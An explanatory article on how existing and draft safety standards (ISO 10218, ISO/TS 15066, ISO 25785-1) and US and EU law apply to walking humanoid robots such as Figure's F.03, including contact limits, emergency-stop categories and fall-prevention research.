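# Figure AI and safety standards for humanoid and legged robots

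## What do existing robot safety standards require, and do they cover a walking humanoid?

Figure AI is an American company that builds humanoid robots, which have two legs, two arms and hands and are roughly as tall as a person. Its second-generation robot, F.02, worked in a BMW car plant in South Carolina, and the company designed the third, F.03, for homes as well as workplaces. Figure wants its robots to do housework among families, without a fence around them or a trained operator nearby.

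Industry relies on published standards to decide whether a robot is safe enough to work near people. The most important, ISO 10218, was developed around robot arms, which are jointed machines bolted to a floor or bench. Much of it applies to a humanoid's arms, but very little applies to its legs.

### Standards, laws and certificates

A safety standard is a technical document, written by a committee of specialists, that sets out how to make a type of product acceptably safe. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes most of the important ones for robots. A standard is not legally binding in itself, but machinery laws tend to state goals and leave the engineering open, and standards supply that detail. In the European Union, the law is the Machinery Directive, and the European edition of ISO's standard for robot arms, *Robotics* (2025), offers "one voluntary means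 of conforming" to it. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a manufacturer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that the product meets the matching parts of the law, within the limits of the standard's scope. A manufacturer that takes another route has to demonstrate for itself that its product meets the law.

A certificate is a testing body's statement that it examined a particular product against all or part of a particular standard. It covers only what the body examined, so a certificate for a robot's battery is not evidence about its gripper.

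Machinery safety standards come in three types. Type A standards set general principles for all machinery, Type B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines (such as emergency stops), and Type C standards cover one kind of machine. Where they conflict, the Type C standard takes precedence for machines that follow it. ISO 10218 is a Type C standard. A machine without a Type C standard still comes under the general rules, but its designer has to work out the specific safety requirements that a committee would otherwise have set.

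All of this rests on risk assessment, and ISO 12100, a Type A standard, gives the method. The assessor first defines the machine's limits, including what it is for, who will be near it, and how people might foreseeably misuse it. The assessor then lists the hazards in each phase of the machine's life and estimates how severe and how likely the harm from each could be. Where the risk is too high, the designer must reduce it, first by changing the design itself (a rounded edge, a weaker motor), then by adding safeguards such as fences and sensors, and only then by warning about any remaining danger. The assessor then repeats the process, because a new guard can create a new place to trap a hand.

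### The arm and the application

ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 is for the manufacturer and treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because the arm leaves the factory with no gripper, workpiece or job. The danger depends on how the arm is later used, since the same arm may move foam blocks or sheet steel. Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that turns the arm into a working installation. It covers the application (robot, tool, workpiece, program and supporting machines) and the cell that surrounds it.

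The previous editions of both parts date from 2011, and ISO replaced them in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the two editions chapter by chapter. The design chapter in Part 1 roughly tripled in size. It now covers cybersecurity, because someone who can reprogram a robot remotely can also make it hit people, and it requires a robot to hold its arm in a safe position when the power fails. The 2025 edition uses ISO 12100 for risk assessment instead of its own method, but the list of tasks an integrator must consider grew from 10 to 22 and now runs from commissioning to disposal.

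The new edition is also more exact about functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, even when parts of it fail. Engineers grade the reliability of each safety function by Performance Level (PL), from a to e, with e the highest. The 2011 edition set PL d as the general requirement. The 2025 edition splits robots into two classes. Class I robots have a moving arm of at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 N (about the weight of a 5 kg bag), move at no more than 250 mm/s, and need only PL b. All other robots are Class II and need PL d. A 61 kg humanoid would fall far outside Class I if its whole body counted as the arm, though the classes were plainly not designed with such a machine in mind.

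The committee removed the term "collaborative robot" and now refers only to a collaborative application, a use in which people and the moving robot share a space. No manufacturer can sell a robot that is "collaborative" in itself, because even a gentle arm can be dangerous when it holds a knife. The integrator has to show that each use is safe.

From 2016, the rules for such uses were in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which supplemented the 2011 standard. Most of it is now in Part 2. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the formula for keeping a safe distance is in a normative annex, so it is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. The table of tolerable forces on the human body is in an informative annex, which is formally only guidance, but the main text refers to it and Hartmann and colleagues consider it essential in practice. Integrators who allow contact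 must now also measure the forces and pressures.

The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade body, published the US edition, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, on 29 October 2025 to replace the 2012 version. Parts 1 and 2 follow the two ISO documents. A third part covers the companies that use robot cells day to day, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

### Keeping a distance

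Speed and separation monitoring is one of the two main ways to let people near a robot that is moving under its own control. It prevents contact by using sensors to track the person and slowing or stopping the robot before the gap closes. The integrator calculates the required gap by adding several distances. The largest is usually how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes. The others are how far the robot moves before and during braking, how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and the possible errors in locating the person and the robot.

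*Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) calculates the separation distance for a light industrial arm moving at up to 1 m/s. The arm needed 0.1 s to react and 0.43 s to stop. ISO/TS 15066 assumes a person walking at 1.6 m/s, who covers 0.85 m in that time. The arm itself moves 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.22 m while braking, for a total of 1.17 m. (The paper uses the arm's average speed for the braking phase, which is slightly more lenient than the specification.) Nearly three quarters of the distance is the person's own walking, so the total depends mostly on how quickly the robot can come to rest. That time is a measurable constant for an arm on a bench, but not for a robot that may topple when it stops.

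The method lowers productivity because the robot idles whenever somebody is nearby. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) criticises its standard form as over-reactive and proposes a controller that uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap during a worst-case stop. Svarny and colleagues took a simpler approach and combined the two methods. Their arm ran at full speed until a person came within about 1.3 m, then slowed to a speed at which a bump would be tolerable, and stopped only when the person's head came within 0.6 m. This arrangement finished the task faster than the others they tried for sharing the space. However, their camera system was a research prototype without the reliability rating a factory would need.

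### Making contact tolerable

Power and force limiting, the other method, allows contact but caps the force and pressure the robot can exert. The integrator works out which parts of the body the robot could strike and whether the person could recoil or would be trapped. The integrator then looks up the limit for each body part, converts it into a maximum robot speed, and measures the force and pressure of real contacts to check them against the limits.

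The limits are based on pain rather than injury. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them largely to a University of Mainz study that recorded the onset of pain in 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. That study used slow, steady pressure, which the specification calls quasi-static contact. The specification allows at least twice the force for transient contact, a blow that lasts less than half a second. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a limit of 280 N in the first half second and 140 N after that. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 standard adopted the method and its limits unchanged.

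To get from a force to a speed, ISO/TS 15066 represents a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, the other is the part of the body that it strikes, and the spring is the flesh. After contact the spring shortens until both masses move at the same speed, and at that instant the force peaks. Conservation of momentum gives the energy stored in the spring by then as ½μv², where v is the relative speed before contact and μ is the "reduced mass" of the pair, found from 1/μ = 1/m(body) + 1/m(robot). A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible relative speed:

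v = F / √(μk)

Take a blow to the chest. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values: a quasi-static limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a body mass of 40 kg. Doubling the force for a transient contact gives 280 N. The reported mass of F.03 is 61 kg. The specification counts half of a robot's moving mass plus whatever it carries, so an empty-handed F.03 enters as 30.5 kg. The reduced mass is then 17.3 kg, and

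v = 280 / √(17.3 × 25,000) ≈ 0.43 m/s

Counting the full 61 kg lowers the speed to 0.36 m/s. Both results are roughly 0.4 m/s, about a quarter of the walking speed assumed for people in the specification. The same calculation for other parts of the body, again with the half-mass rule and a doubled force, gives very different results.

| Body region | Quasi-static limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Body mass (kg) | Highest speed for a 61 kg robot (m/s) |
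|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.53 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.43 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.42 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.23 |

A hand is light and moves away when struck, but a lower leg bearing a person's weight does not, so the specification assigns it the mass of the whole person, and the permitted speed drops well below walking pace. The table omits the head because, as Svarny and colleagues read the specification, it permits no contact there that carries any energy. That matters for a robot whose hands can reach a person's face.

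These speeds are only illustrations. ISO/TS 15066 was written with robot arms in mind, and the half-mass rule is crude even for them. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which it was often too strict and, in some arm positions, too lax. For a humanoid, the error could also go either way. The chest limit would rise to 0.84 m/s if a swinging forearm had an effective mass of only 5 kg, and drop to 0.39 m/s if the robot walked into someone while holding a 10 kg box.

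Trapping a person against a wall is worse because they cannot recoil. For this case, Zanella and colleagues recommend using the slow-contact limit with a formula that leaves out the body's mass, which gives about 0.16 m/s for the chest. Pressure has separate limits, which matter when the contact area is small. Svarny and colleagues allowed 240 N on one square centimetre of chest, which would limit the 61 kg robot to 0.36 m/s.

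The model also leaves out much of what happens when a heavy machine hits a person. *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) points out that it has only one point of contact and one direction of motion. It also excludes friction, repeated impacts and secondary collisions, such as a person hitting the floor after the robot knocks them over.

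### Where the standards stop

The arm standard is usable, if awkward, for a humanoid until the robot walks. Part 1 does not cover hazards from mobility where a robot is part of a mobile platform or a driverless truck. The 2025 edition added mobile platforms to the definition of an industrial robot, so an arm on wheels now counts as one, but the standard still excludes the hazards of its movement from place to place. An annex to the European edition, which matches the clauses of Part 1 to the Machinery Directive, marks the Directive's whole chapter on the hazards of moving machinery "Not covered". A humanoid maker that followed Part 1 fully would therefore gain no presumption of conformity for the robot's walking.

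Two other standards cover machines that work near people, but neither appears to cover a humanoid in a factory. ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless industrial trucks, which carry pallets around warehouses, and ISO 13482 applies to personal care and service robots. According to a notice from the MTA, a British trade body for manufacturing technology, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that have to balance, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial sites. The notice concerned a proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, and people who propose a standard have a reason to find a gap, but the published scope of ISO 10218 supports what they say about that standard.

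The limited scope of ISO 10218 creates a further difficulty for Figure in particular. The standard applies in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and Part 1 expressly excludes consumer products for household use. If an F.03 moved from a factory to a home, ISO 10218 would no longer apply, even if the motors and software stayed the same. Evidence that an integrator gathered under the standard would not be enough to show that the robot was safe in a house with children. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, fewer dealt with standards, and work on key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

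Applying the existing truck rules to a humanoid's legs and the arm rules to its arms does not work. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, explained why at the Automate trade show in 2025. She argued that wheeled mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact (Tech Briefs, 2025). They monitor the distance to a person and stop when it gets too short. A humanoid, however, is useful because it touches things, which Wise said is very hard to do "if your safety principle is never touch anything." Wise had a competing product to sell, but she made no exception for it when she said that there were "zero" humanoids able to share a space safely with people, even when the two are not handling the same object.

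Her point applies to both methods. A warehouse robot can treat every person as an obstacle and keep well clear, but a humanoid that hands someone a box has to come within reach. At that distance, only power and force limiting is available, which restricts the robot to roughly the speeds in the table and relies on a contact model that doesn't account for falls.

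## Why can a walking robot not simply be switched off?

Most machines stop when they lose power, and then stay still. A saw coasts to a halt, and the brakes of a robot arm clamp shut as soon as the current stops. Safety engineers therefore treat the unpowered state as the safe state. Opening a switch is enough to reach it, and nothing has to keep working afterwards. A broken wire or a crashed computer can also bring the machine to a safe stop. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive.

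A standing biped has actively controlled stability, meaning that its motors continuously correct its balance, so it may fall without power. Aaron Prather, who chaired a study group on humanoids at the engineering body IEEE, told MIT Technology Review that pressing the red button on a traditional robot cuts the power and stops it, but that doing so on a humanoid would probably make it fall. Nathan Bivans, technology chief of the robot safety vendor FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall could be worse than the hazard that prompted the stop.

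By a rough calculation, a 61 kg robot such as F.03 releases about 480 J if its centre of mass drops 0.8 m. Under the spring model behind the contact limits, the chest may absorb at most F²/2k = 280²/(2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 J. Only part of the fall's energy would go into a person underneath, but the total is about 300 times that limit.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power, while category 2 does the same but leaves the power on.

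A balancing robot can use a category 0 stop only if it is already sitting, lying or hanging from a support. A category 1 stop works if the robot first reaches a posture that holds without power, such as kneeling on all fours. A robot that stops upright needs a category 2 stop, because it would fall once the power was cut.

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the power off. A humanoid that responds to the button by standing still under power does not comply, but one that kneels and then switches off can. A protective stop, which is triggered by a safeguard such as a light curtain, may leave the power on.

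### Stopping in mid-stride

Keeping the power on does not guarantee a safe stop either. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Siemens study published in August, points out that whether a robot can stop safely depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet down, it has a wide base and can slow quickly. On one foot, it generally cannot freeze and has to finish the step before it can stand still.

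To come to rest, a walking robot has to brake with its standing foot or take another step. The simplest model of walking treats the robot as a mass at constant height h on a weightless leg. In this model, the robot has to put its weight on the "capture point", which lies v√(h/g) ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the forward speed and g is 9.81 m/s². For h = 0.9 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the capture point is 0.15 m ahead. This may still be under the toes of the standing foot, in which case the robot can brake by pressing them down. At 1 m/s, the point is 0.30 m ahead, beyond the end of a normal foot, so the robot has to step there.

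An abrupt halt can unbalance a walking robot more than its controller can correct. The stride therefore sets a minimum stopping time, and any safety distance has to allow for the point in the stride when stopping takes longest.

### The Siemens test cell

Ding and colleagues examined how much of a humanoid's safety system existing methods could certify. They put a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, in a 3 m by 1.5 m cell, where it carried a one-inch cube between two workstations. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell and a light curtain guarded the open side. If a person crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless stop signal. The robot then had to halt and stay balanced until an operator reset the system.

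Safety engineers divide such a system into detection, evaluation and reaction. Here the light curtain and the button handled detection, and the safety controller evaluated their signals. The reaction covered everything from the wireless signal to the robot standing still.

ISO 13849-1, which defines Performance Levels (PL), gives a method for grading each link. The assessor considers the link's redundancy, how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, what share of such failures self-tests catch, and whether one cause could disable both channels. Together these factors give the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which must be less than one in a million for PL d and less than one in ten million for PL e.

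For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for a conventional emergency stop. Its reaction link is a pair of contactors, heavy-duty switches that disconnect the motors. If one sticks, the other still cuts the power, and monitoring reveals the fault. The pair has a dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 690 million hours, which meets PL e. The complete chain has a rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which also meets PL e.

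These figures are for the reference design, and Ding and colleagues did not recalculate them for their cell. They argue that the same methods could assess the cell's detection and evaluation links, which use certified components. In the reaction link, however, a radio connection, an ordinary onboard computer and the G1's proprietary balancing software replace the contactors. The computer is not safety-rated, and the software has no established failure rate or record of how it behaves when parts of it fail. The software also has to keep working after the stop, whereas an open contactor needs neither energy nor computation. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap" and do not claim that the whole system reaches PL e.

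They also timed each stage of a stop:

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Wireless signal reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Measured; limit configured |
| Robot's computer handles the signal | 5–20 ms | Measured |
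| Robot comes to rest | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 s, almost all of which is the robot's own stopping time. That total seems to include 39 ms for the wireless signal. If the signal took the full 192 ms that the system allows before declaring the connection lost, the total would be about 1.27 s.

The study's clearest result is that the robot came to a balanced standstill without falling in all 12 trials of lost communication. The team broke the connection in four ways, three times each: they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired link and stopped the safety controller. The robot took 0.5 to 1.3 s to come to a standstill. This is encouraging, but 12 trials cannot show that falls are rare. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would still complete 12 stops in a row without falling about 7% of the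 time.

Ding and colleagues left four measurements for later work: how stopping distance changes with speed, how often the system stops for no reason, how available it is for work, and how many lost wireless messages it can tolerate. They also did not break down stopping times by phase of the stride, although by their own analysis the phase is the critical variable. They tentatively liken the G1's halt to a category 1 stop, but a robot that remains standing under power is closer to category 2.

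### How much room a slow stop needs

ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, turns stopping time into distance:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard, K is a person's approach speed, and T is the total time from detection to standstill. C is the allowance for a reaching hand, as in speed and separation monitoring. For a curtain that detects objects of d millimetres, C is 8(d − 14) mm, so a curtain that detects 30 mm objects adds 0.13 m to S.

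The standard sets the approach speed K at 1600 mm/s for a walking person. With the Siemens worst case of 1.1 s, K × T is 1.76 m, so the curtain has to be 1.76 m plus C from the nearest point the robot can reach. That is more than the cell's shorter side. With 1.27 s instead, the distance rises to 2.04 m plus C. A machine with a total stopping time of 0.2 s needs only 0.32 m plus C at the same approach speed.

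The formula also assumes that the hazard is stationary, but a humanoid may be walking towards the curtain. At 0.5 m/s it could cover another 0.55 m in 1.1 s, which brings the distance to 2.31 m plus C. This figure is cautious because the robot slows down as it stops. If it braked evenly over the last second, it would cover only about 0.3 m.

A fixed cell can accommodate such distances with a larger floor area or a slower robot. A humanoid without a fence has to keep the space clear wherever it goes. *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks recommends a similar margin of three metres as a rule of thumb.

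### Getting down before the power goes

The most direct solution is to lower the robot before cutting power, which Agility Robotics learned from experience with Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of Digit that relied on a safety controller outside the robot and would fall if it lost contact with that controller. Agility then put a safety controller on the robot and added a category 1 stop.

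Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that Digit has a set time to try to reach a safe state. It might drop whatever it is carrying and get down on all fours before it switches off. The robot then doesn't have to balance indefinitely, but it still has to balance on the way down, and a dropped load can also hurt someone. In a March 2025 press release, Agility Robotics said the safety controller's functions met PL d, but it gave no such grade for the movement that lowers the robot, which is the part that corresponds to the contactors.

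In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. It had kept every Digit deployed until then behind them. Claims Journal reports in *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that the robot detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, but that humanoids with legs remain less predictable and riskier around people than similar machines on wheels. Digit 5 weighs 284 pounds (129 kg), according to Koetsier's *Agility Launches Digit 5* (2026), so it would release about twice as much energy as F.03 in a fall from the same height. Early access starts in mid-2027, so there is no record yet of how it performs among workers at customers' sites.

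### Predicting whether a stop will work

Another approach is to have software continuously estimate whether the robot could still stop safely, so that it can stop before it gets into a position from which it would fall. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained such a monitor for the G1. They recorded the robot's state at many moments during a task, simulated a stop from each one, and noted whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. A neural network learned to predict the result. To save effort, the team sampled most densely where the network's predictions were worst.

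On recordings from five new runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones, so it would often stop the robot needlessly. The team again took the "true" outcomes from simulation. At least in the simulated task, most unsafe cases involved the upper body hitting something while the legs stood still, so the results are weaker evidence about balance than they first appear. In simulations with higher floor friction, the monitor recognised 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%, because the feet gripped the floor instead of slipping a little, and the robot tipped over them.

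Sun and colleagues argue that a stricter setting could satisfy SIL 2, a grade on a parallel scale that roughly matches PL d. At that setting, the monitor caught 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but also rejected 38% of safe ones. The argument is weak because SIL 2 for machinery limits dangerous failures per hour, including failures of sensors and computers, and accuracy on simulated states cannot establish that a system meets that limit. Ding and colleagues describe the monitor's output as a probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee, and three of the four also worked on the monitor.

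Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, went further and gave the robot a fallback for when it cannot stop upright. Their system makes two separate estimates of whether a stop will succeed. It attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings, or a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches the motors to a damping mode, in which they only resist movement as the robot goes down.

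In simulation, the G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from human movements. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and dropped between 2 and 3 m/s. In a separate test on familiar kinds of movement, the monitor wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed, or 3.9%. It also rejected about 10% of the stops that would have succeeded, and each such error would send a robot to the floor unnecessarily. On unfamiliar movements, the combined estimates wrongly approved 18.5% of the stops that failed.

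The team also ran 150 trials on a real G1. Three of 30 stops failed during the easiest movement and 28 of 30 during the hardest. However, the team had not logged the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the monitor's own readings, so the trials are a poor independent check. Even the best of these error rates is a few per cent per stop, and nobody has yet converted them into the hourly failure rate that a Performance Level requires.

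### Fixing the goal and not the method

Bivans proposes that a robot slow down, change its route or pause as risk rises. It would judge how much room it needs from its speed, the floor's friction and the height of its centre of gravity. This approach should make hard stops rarer, though he offers no measurements, and the robot would still need a last resort for when these responses fail.

Federico Vicentini, head of product safety at Boston Dynamics, chairs the ISO group writing a standard for robots with actively controlled stability. Because there are so many competing designs, he thinks a standard should set a goal and let designers choose how to meet it. He told MIT Technology Review that he wants clear expectations of safety that do not limit innovation. Boston Dynamics makes both the four-legged Spot and the two-legged Atlas, and a rule that suited one could easily be wrong for the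 other.

This freedom makes it harder to show that the robot stops safely. The designer of a conventional machine can buy two contactors with known failure data and use a method that assessors already accept. A humanoid maker that invents its own way of stopping must prove that the method works from every point in the stride and when parts of the robot fail.

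## What will ISO 25785-1 cover, and which rules apply until then?

ISO 25785-1 is the planned Type C standard for robots that have to balance. It would give humanoid makers and their assessors common requirements, so each company would no longer have to build its own case for a safe stop from scratch. The text is still a draft, and only its scope is public. Until ISO publishes the standard, companies work under general laws on workplaces and machinery, which differ between the United States, the European Union and China.

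### Which robots the draft covers

ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots with actively controlled stability that travel on the ground in an industrial environment. A robot has actively controlled stability if it "requires an active control in order to remain balanced" and could become unstable without power. The scope includes two-legged humanoids, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels, with or without arms.

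ISO 25785-1 does not cover a humanoid torso on a stable wheeled base. That robot would probably come under a related draft, ISO 26058-1, and ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* expressly excludes balancing robots from that draft. Two robots with identical arms, doing the same job in the same factory, could therefore fall under different standards if one has to balance and the other has a stable base.

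The draft covers only industrial environments, meaning workplaces that keep the public out or restrict its access, so it excludes homes and public places. Like ISO 10218, it would cover an F.03 in a car plant but not in a family kitchen or a shop full of customers. As currently scoped, ISO 25785-1 will not govern a robot that folds laundry at home, although Stacker writes that the standards for Digit in a warehouse eventually will.

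For other settings, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. A new edition, for personal and commercial uses, had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for service robots*. It may help makers of home humanoids, but it is unclear how far it deals with balance. In his 2025 slides, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather judged that no standard then in force fully addressed the risks of dynamic balance.

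The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that walks by itself but calls on a remote operator when it gets stuck would therefore seem to remain in scope. A remotely steered humanoid in a home is outside the draft both because it is in a home and because a person steers it. Prather told Deccan Herald that such robots are "new territory".

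Even for robots in scope, the draft does not cover the hazards of freezers, explosive atmospheres, or dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. A company that wanted to use humanoids in a frozen-food warehouse or a foundry would have to assess those hazards separately.

Part 1 covers the robot itself. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integration, which would cover the application the robot is used in, much as Part 2 of ISO 10218 does for robot arms. The integrator has to decide how wide the aisles should be, what the robot may carry and who may walk past it. ISO gives no date for Part 2, so a factory may be able to buy a humanoid that meets Part 1 before there is a matching standard for installing it.

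Large fleets make that gap more serious. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership between Agility and FORT Robotics that adds a handheld stop control and systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. Such safeguards are as much a part of the site as of the robot.

### From proposal to publication

Agility Robotics proposed the standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The company's Melonee Wise preferred the phrase "dynamically stable industrial mobile manipulators" because she found "humanoid" too vague. A practical argument for the proposal was that such machines were already in use, as the MTA notice pointed out, and their numbers would probably grow.

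ISO gives every project a stage code, which makes its progress fairly easy to follow.

| Stage | What happens | ISO 25785-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10: Proposal | ISO members decide whether to start | Approved |
| 20: Preparation | Experts write a working draft | Comment period closed on 21 June 2025 (20.60) |
| 30: Committee | Committee members review the draft | Consultation under way in June 2026 (30.20) |
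| 40: Enquiry | All ISO members may comment and vote | Still to come in June 2026 |
| 50: Approval | Members vote on the final text | Still to come in June 2026 |
| 60: Publication | ISO issues the standard | Expected around mid-2028 |

The expected date comes from *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a technology supplier that takes part in the ISO working group. The article describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025. Comments on ISO's working draft (2025) had closed a month earlier, so Novanta is presumably counting from a later milestone than the first draft. In September 2025, Prather expected standards for humanoids to take another 18 to 36 months, that is, until some point between March 2027 and September 2028. The early end of that range now looks hard to meet, because two rounds of voting remained as of June 2026.

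Robot manufacturers lead much of the work. Tech Briefs names three leaders of the US delegation: Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, project leader Kevin Reese of Agility, and Carole Franklin of the trade body A3. Werner reports in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* that 40 to 50 experts met in Barcelona to work on the standard. Manufacturers know best how their machines fail, but they also gain if the requirements suit their existing designs. The later votes partly check this because they include countries with no humanoid maker to protect.

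### The dispute over strictness

The Information's *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids* reported that there is already a rift over how strict the rules should be. One point of debate is whether a stop button within easy reach is the safest option, according to the newsletter FutureParty. Figure's former head of product safety alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him after he tried to adopt stringent safety guidelines. Figure denies the allegation, according to Deccan Herald.

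A standard could cap the rate of injuries. A hypothetical limit might be one severe injury from falling per million operating hours. That number matches the failure rate for PL d, but the limit is less strict than it looks because it counts injuries rather than failures, and a fall injures someone only if a person is in the way. Suppose a robot makes one abrupt stop an hour and falls in 1% of them. It would fall 10,000 times in a million hours, and would still meet the limit if only one of those falls severely injured a person. That is hardly plausible if people work within reach of the robot, but it might be if they are several metres away.

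It would also be hard to show that a robot meets such a limit. Even a fleet with no severe injuries would need about three million hours of operation before anyone could be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per million hours. Agility had logged just over 65,000 hours at customers' sites by September 2026, according to Claims Journal. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the record could only rule out rates above roughly 46 per million hours. It is also weak evidence about falls onto people, because the robots worked behind barriers. A fleet of 150 robots, each running 16 hours a day for 300 days a year, would need a little over four years to reach three million hours.

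A manufacturer would therefore have to rely mainly on tests and engineering analysis, and there is no agreed way to measure how stable a humanoid is. The IEEE study group that Prather chaired did preliminary work toward one. Oitzman (2025) reports in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* that more than 60 people took part in this work for over a year. The group's final report recommends work on classifying humanoids, measuring their stability, and making their interactions with people safe and understandable. For stability, the group wants numerical measures, test methods, and rules for how a robot should respond when it begins to fall.

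In his slides, Prather proposes that bodies such as ASTM International (where he works), IEEE and the US measurement institute NIST define how to measure stability, while ISO and ANSI set rules for how robots should behave when they lose their balance or when a person does something unexpected. This split is sensible, but ISO's committee may have to settle its requirements before the tests that would verify them are ready. Prather also recommends classifying a robot by its abilities, its setting and the risks to people, regardless of how human it looks. He described the group's report as a starting point.

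### The United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specific to robots. Its general rules still apply, including those on guarding machines and isolating their power before maintenance. Workers have to lay a humanoid down or hang it from a support before isolating its power.

When no specific rule applies, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

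OSHA can use voluntary standards as evidence of which hazards an industry recognises and which precautions are feasible. It can point to R15.06 when an employer leaves a robot arm unguarded, but it has no equivalent for a walking robot that falls on someone. Manufacturers discuss that hazard openly, so an employer would struggle to deny that the industry recognises it, but could still argue about which precautions were feasible. A published ISO 25785-1 would make that argument harder. Interim US guidelines could do the same sooner, if the industry agreed on any.

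The clause binds employers, so a factory is responsible for the safety of its own workers, and Figure for the safety of its own staff. It does not require Figure to get approval before selling a robot, and it does not protect a family at home, where consumer product law and the threat of a lawsuit apply instead.

Insurers and customers can be stricter than the law. A customer can require compliance with a standard as a condition of purchase, or insist on a fence. An insurer can raise its price or refuse cover if it cannot estimate the risk. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, told Stacker that insurers need to understand "the risk they are underwriting", and that an industry-wide standard is the best way to help them do so. Agility is building a certification scheme for insurers. The scheme could bring some discipline before 2028, but because a manufacturer is designing it, competitors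 and insurers will have little reason to trust it without outside scrutiny.

### The European Union

EU law requires more. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer has to assess the risks, meet the law's essential safety requirements, compile technical documentation and attach the CE mark, which declares that the product complies. The Machinery Directive sets these duties until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces it and applies directly in every member state. Both laws cover consumer machines as well as factory machines, so they apply to home humanoids.

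Manufacturers may carry out the assessment themselves for most machines. However, the Regulation requires an independent body to examine certain systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. This could affect humanoids that use a neural network to decide whether it is safe to stop. It is open to interpretation whether the requirement covers a network that finishes its training before the robot is sold, but a manufacturer can avoid the question by using conventional software for the safety function.

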